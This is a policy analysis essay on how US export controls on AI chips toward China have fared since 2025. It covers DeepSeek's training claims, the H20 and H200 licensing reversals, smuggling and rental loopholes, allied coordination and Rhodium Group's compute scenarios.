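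DeepSeek answered in the revised R1 paper that it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not intentionally added synthetic data from OpenAI. It conceded that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. This answer covers only the first stage of training, before the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

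R1-Zero is DeepSeek's better defence against the claim that its models learned to reason from OpenAI's. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers and gave it no worked solutions to imitate, so most of the rise in its mathematics score can be explained without help from OpenAI. The base model may still have started out stronger because its training data included OpenAI output.

Chip controls cannot prevent distillation, because OpenAI sells answers to the public and anyone can save them. But distillation is more useful for following a rival than for overtaking it, since a developer that depends on copying a rival's answers needs the rival to produce them first.

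If leaks in the export controls explain DeepSeek's models, investigators should find that a substantial part of China's compute comes through those leaks, and closing them should increase the American advantage.

### What has happened since

At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones, and Washington was still arguing over how to preserve the American lead. The gap was also a few months in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Chinese developers have therefore stayed in contention without catching up. If scarcity were an advantage, one would expect them to have caught up. These comparisons are rough and cover only released models, so they miss any stronger ones that companies have kept to themselves.

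DeepSeek's later models offer only limited evidence about the effect of the controls. V3.2, its flagship of December 2025, has 685 billion parameters according to the programmer Simon Willison, almost exactly as many as V3 had a year earlier. DeepSeek may have kept the size the same because it was short of chips or because it preferred models that are cheap to run.

DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, about fifteen months after R1 according to *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online book. Nvidia's shares reportedly fell by just over 1 percent on the next trading day, while shares of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by about 10 percent. Investors had evidently stopped treating an efficient Chinese model as a threat to Nvidia's sales. But judging the controls by V4 would require knowing which chips DeepSeek trained it on, how many it used, and where it got them, which share prices don't show.

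Opinion in the United States also remains divided. In December, a commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that the controls had "barely slowed China down" and that Washington should abandon them.

The leak explanation has gained the most support. Rhodium Group estimates that the American advantage in compute in 2027 would rise from sixfold to twelvefold if the government enforced its rules against smuggling and against renting chips abroad, and withdrew the licences for Nvidia's H200. That implies that about half the compute available to Chinese firms would come through those three channels. Only some of it would be smuggled, since H200s sold under licence are legal. The number of chips smuggled so far is still unknown. Senators pressed Nvidia's Jensen Huang for a number on 3 December 2026, and McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* examines the questions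 that remained unanswered.

Closing the channels would affect the models' capabilities less than the doubling suggests. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, doubling compute equals roughly two and a half months of progress at the current pace. Closing the channels would have a larger effect on how many experiments Chinese labs can run and how many customers they can serve.

### Why one model cannot settle it

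The effect of the controls is the difference between what China achieved and what it would have achieved without them, and only the first can be observed. V3 shows that a skilled team could train a near-leading model on about 2,000 H800s, but not what the same team would have built with 20,000 H100s. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who heads national security policy at Anthropic, says people should be making this comparison, and that without the controls "we'd be in a much tighter race today". His employer competes with DeepSeek, and his answer is a judgement about a counterfactual. But the comparison is the right one, and people who say the controls failed need to make it too.

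DeepSeek is also unrepresentative of Chinese AI labs. Schneider and colleagues point out that China's AI community rarely mentioned it before December 2024, and it drew the world's attention because it had done so well. Many other Chinese labs worked under the same rules with less success, so judging the controls by DeepSeek alone could understate their effect. A fairer test would compare Chinese labs that could rent chips abroad with similar labs that could not, before and after each rule change, but the labs do not publish how much compute they have.

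## How the chip controls have held up since 2025

Turpin's 2023 interview implies three conditions for chip controls to work. The controls have to cover a whole country, not just named companies. Allies have to match them, and the government has to keep adjusting them as the rival responds. Since January 2025, Washington has tightened the controls, loosened them and tightened them again, and it has fallen short on all three.

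### The rules from January 2025 to November 2026

Biden administration officials feared that China was buying chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). In January 2025, in the administration's last weeks, they issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which took more than 200 pages to set out a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw it, days before companies had to comply. In *Zero Day Attack*, a September 2025 issue of his newsletter, Turpin wrote that Nvidia had used "suitcases of money" to kill the rule. He gave no evidence for this and did not defend the rule's contents.

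The next dispute was over the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China after the October 2023 rules. Lennart Heim, a compute policy specialist, called this "the typical game" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the chip, with officials setting a limit and new chips appearing just below it. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Asia Times describes the move as part of that spring's tariff fight. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth.

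The ban lasted three months. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump at the White House, the company announced on 15 July that sales would resume, as FDD's *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025) recounts. In August the administration took 15 percent of the revenue in return. Turpin called the reversal a "disastrous cave" to Nvidia's lobbying. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025), said the sales were linked to a deal on rare-earth magnets. Both explanations may be true. If Lutnick's is, China used a chokepoint of its own to loosen the American one, a possibility that fits poorly with Turpin's account of chips as leverage.

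On 8 December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. A Chinese commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale* cites a CSET estimate that the H200's processing performance is nearly ten times the previous limit for chips sold to China. An unnamed source in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) said Trump had concluded that the risk was lower because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. But that comparison doesn't account for how many systems Huawei can build.

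The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on 13 January 2026 by promising to review H200 licence applications case by case. The next day Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on the same chips. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the two measures together work as a 25 percent export fee. The rule also caps sales to China at half of sales to American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts that cap at about 890,000 chips, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates up to a million. Even the lower figure is more than four times the number of advanced AI chips that American officials thought Huawei could make in 2025. Turpin has made no known comment on the H200 decision or any of the 2026 rules.

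Washington then began to tighten the controls again. Officials feared that Chinese firms had bought Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, through subsidiaries abroad, and in May 2026 the government issued guidance to stop this (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). Another gap let Chinese companies rent time on Nvidia processors in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

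A rule issued on 16 November 2026 addresses renting by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to Rhodium Group, it also adds licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of diversion to China is high, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Rhodium calls it the biggest step on technology controls of Trump's second term, and reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although BIS issued it. According to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, the rule's strictness will depend partly on Lutnick, who has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

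### Covering a whole country

The October 2022 rule covered every buyer in China, which Turpin considered its great advance. But Chinese developers can also use chips located outside China. The Commerce Department extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' overseas facilities in October 2023, yet in 2026 officials were still worried about purchases by overseas subsidiaries. Renting chips was a wider gap, because the owner need not be Chinese.

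More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have also ended up in China itself, according to SemiAnalysis data cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is around a million chips, roughly as many as the H200 rule would let companies sell legally. Prosecutors have documented far less. Operation Gatekeeper, a case discussed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H200 decision, involved $160 million worth of chips, or about 5,000 at $30,000 each. The difference could mean that the authorities catch very little or that the SemiAnalysis figure is too high, but Huang's earlier statement that there was "no evidence" of diversion can no longer be defended.

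The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, makes weak enforcement the more likely explanation. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and for months delayed putting the company on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Huang resigned as chief executive in November, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. He was back in the job by early December. On 23 November the department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies. Naming individual users is the old method, and new front companies can get around it.

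### Getting allies to match

Allied controls have held but have never fully matched the American ones. The Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States in January 2023 to restrict chipmaking equipment. The three governments then disagreed over which Chinese companies and which machines to cover, and over whether their citizens could service equipment already in China. According to The Wire China, the American rules were stricter on each point. In December 2024 Washington claimed authority over advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world with American technology, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

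Turpin compared this arrangement to CoCom, whose members shared a fear of the Soviet bloc. Japan joined partly to stop China from developing AI for military use. But Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that his government was also following the American lead, because it could accept losing Chinese sales but not a conflict with the United States. An ally that is following Washington has less reason to maintain its controls when Washington itself starts allowing sales. In August 2025 the administration took its share of Nvidia's H20 revenue, and within weeks it told the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix that they would need individual licences to send equipment to their own factories in China.

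### Adjusting to the rival

Washington has adjusted its rules often. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that officials drew the lines with the information they had, and that the information kept changing. This is the "action counteraction cycle" that Turpin described. But he assumed that the United States would adjust its rules to keep its lead. In 2025 it was also adjusting them in response to tariffs and magnets, and the H20 chip went from legal to banned and back to legal, though its capabilities had not changed.

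The adjustments were also slow. Nvidia sold the H20 for over a year before the April 2025 ban, and the gap that allowed renting lasted until November 2026. The government had also lost many of the people who understood the technology. One former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Licence approvals almost stopped in 2025 and tens of thousands of applications piled up, which kept some chips and tools from Chinese companies even though no one had decided to block them.

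### Whether to sell to China at all

Nvidia and David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, think that selling chips is a better way to stay ahead. They expect developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software to keep buying them, which takes customers away from Huawei and pays for American research. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) quotes Lutnick as saying that the administration wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Mark Dalton argues in R Street Institute's *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits* that controls give Chinese companies "an imperative" to develop their own chips, which they will then also sell to other countries. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* doubts that the sales policy can work, but agrees that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance.

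Twenty former officials and analysts argued the opposite in July 2025, in the letter to Lutnick published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Although the H20 trains models slowly, they pointed out that it beats the banned H100 at inference, on which the newest reasoning models depend. Their other main argument was that H20s use many of the same components and factories as the Blackwell chips that American companies were waiting for. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s. The January 2026 rule partly addresses this concern by requiring exporters to show that their sales to China will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Specialists were divided even within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, where Michael Brown signed the letter and Daniel Castro had welcomed the renewed sales.

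Turpin did not sign the letter, but he made similar arguments in his newsletter. In *A Tale of Two Narratives*, from August 2025, he also made the connection to AI that he did not make in his 2023 interview. He argues that power in this century will come from combining software with batteries, electric motors and power electronics, and that countries that master all four will set the rules for the rest. He writes that AI "is simply software" and that Nvidia's chips, with the programs that control them, are the backbone of the system.

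He then turned to the claim that Chinese revenue pays for American research. By his count, Nvidia had spent more than $89 billion on buying back its own shares since 2023, while research and development fell from 27.2 percent of revenue to 14.2 percent in a year and was heading for 9.9 percent. Turpin overstates his case when he says research spending "essentially flat-lined". Revenue more than doubled in each of the two years, so on his own percentages research spending rose by at least 45 percent over the two years. His main point still holds, because a company that could spend so much on buybacks did not need Chinese sales to pay for its research. The early controls had not cut off those sales either. The Wire China reports that Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of the total fell from 21 to 13 percent.

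Turpin also backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill from Republican senator Jim Banks that would make chip companies fill American orders first. He called it "a good compromise". It would work almost like a ban on exports to China while demand exceeds supply, and would loosen by itself if production caught up.

Neither side of this dispute had allowed enough for how Beijing would react. After the H20 reversal, Chinese regulators investigated whether Nvidia's chips had back doors. Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that days after the H200 rule, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chips could not enter the country, and the authorities told technology companies not to buy them unless absolutely necessary. The newsletter AI Central points out that the two governments' demands also conflicted, because American conditions required the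 H200s to stay inside China, while Beijing wanted companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad.

This hurts the case for sales more than the case against them. Chinese companies cannot become addicted to a chip that their own government keeps out, and Washington had given Beijing a good reason to keep it out. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, which reviews the Chinese debate over buying H200s, describes the H20 as the clearest proof that access granted one day can disappear the next. Turpin's theory predicted something like this, since he expects each side in a cold war to reduce its dependence on the other. The signatories of the July letter also have to concede that chips Beijing turns away neither speed up Chinese AI nor take supply from Americans. But Beijing's preference for using Nvidia chips abroad pushed Chinese demand towards foreign data centres, which the American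 rules did not yet cover.

### What Rhodium expects, and what Congress may do

Rhodium's December 2026 study compares two policies. In the first, Washington makes deals, and Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud companies, where officials can monitor it. In the second, Washington strictly enforces the controls and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the compute installed in the United States in 2030 as a multiple of the total available to Chinese firms.

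| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals and supervised renting | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement therefore matters most if China's own factories do poorly. In that case it more than triples the American advantage, while it raises the advantage by two thirds if they do well. If both countries put the same share of their compute into training, those increases equal about four and a half months and two months of progress, respectively, on Ho and colleagues' capability scale.

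How much a few months matter depends on what happens to AI in that time. Rhodium traces the whole dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of controls think that the first country to automate this fully could gain a decisive lead, so even a short delay to China now would matter a great deal. They add that American companies can slow down for safety only if China does too. Huang and others who favour sales expect AI to develop gradually, like an ordinary technology, in which case a few months matter much less than who supplies the world's chips.

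Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a "muddled path" between its two scenarios, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing. That path would have its own drawback, since Beijing would keep building its own chip industry either way. Rhodium says Washington has to close the channels for smuggling and unregulated renting first under both of its policies.

Congress could make chip policy less muddled. In early December 2026 it was weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, and The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reports that White House officials had sent comments on the proposals in late October. Nanos and colleagues list two further bills. The Remote Access Security Act would put controls on rented computing into law, and the MATCH Act is meant to bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment up to the American level. One reason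 to want Congress involved is that a president can't trade away a statute as easily as a Commerce Department rule. In 2023, Turpin likewise asked for the limits on American investment in China to be written into law.
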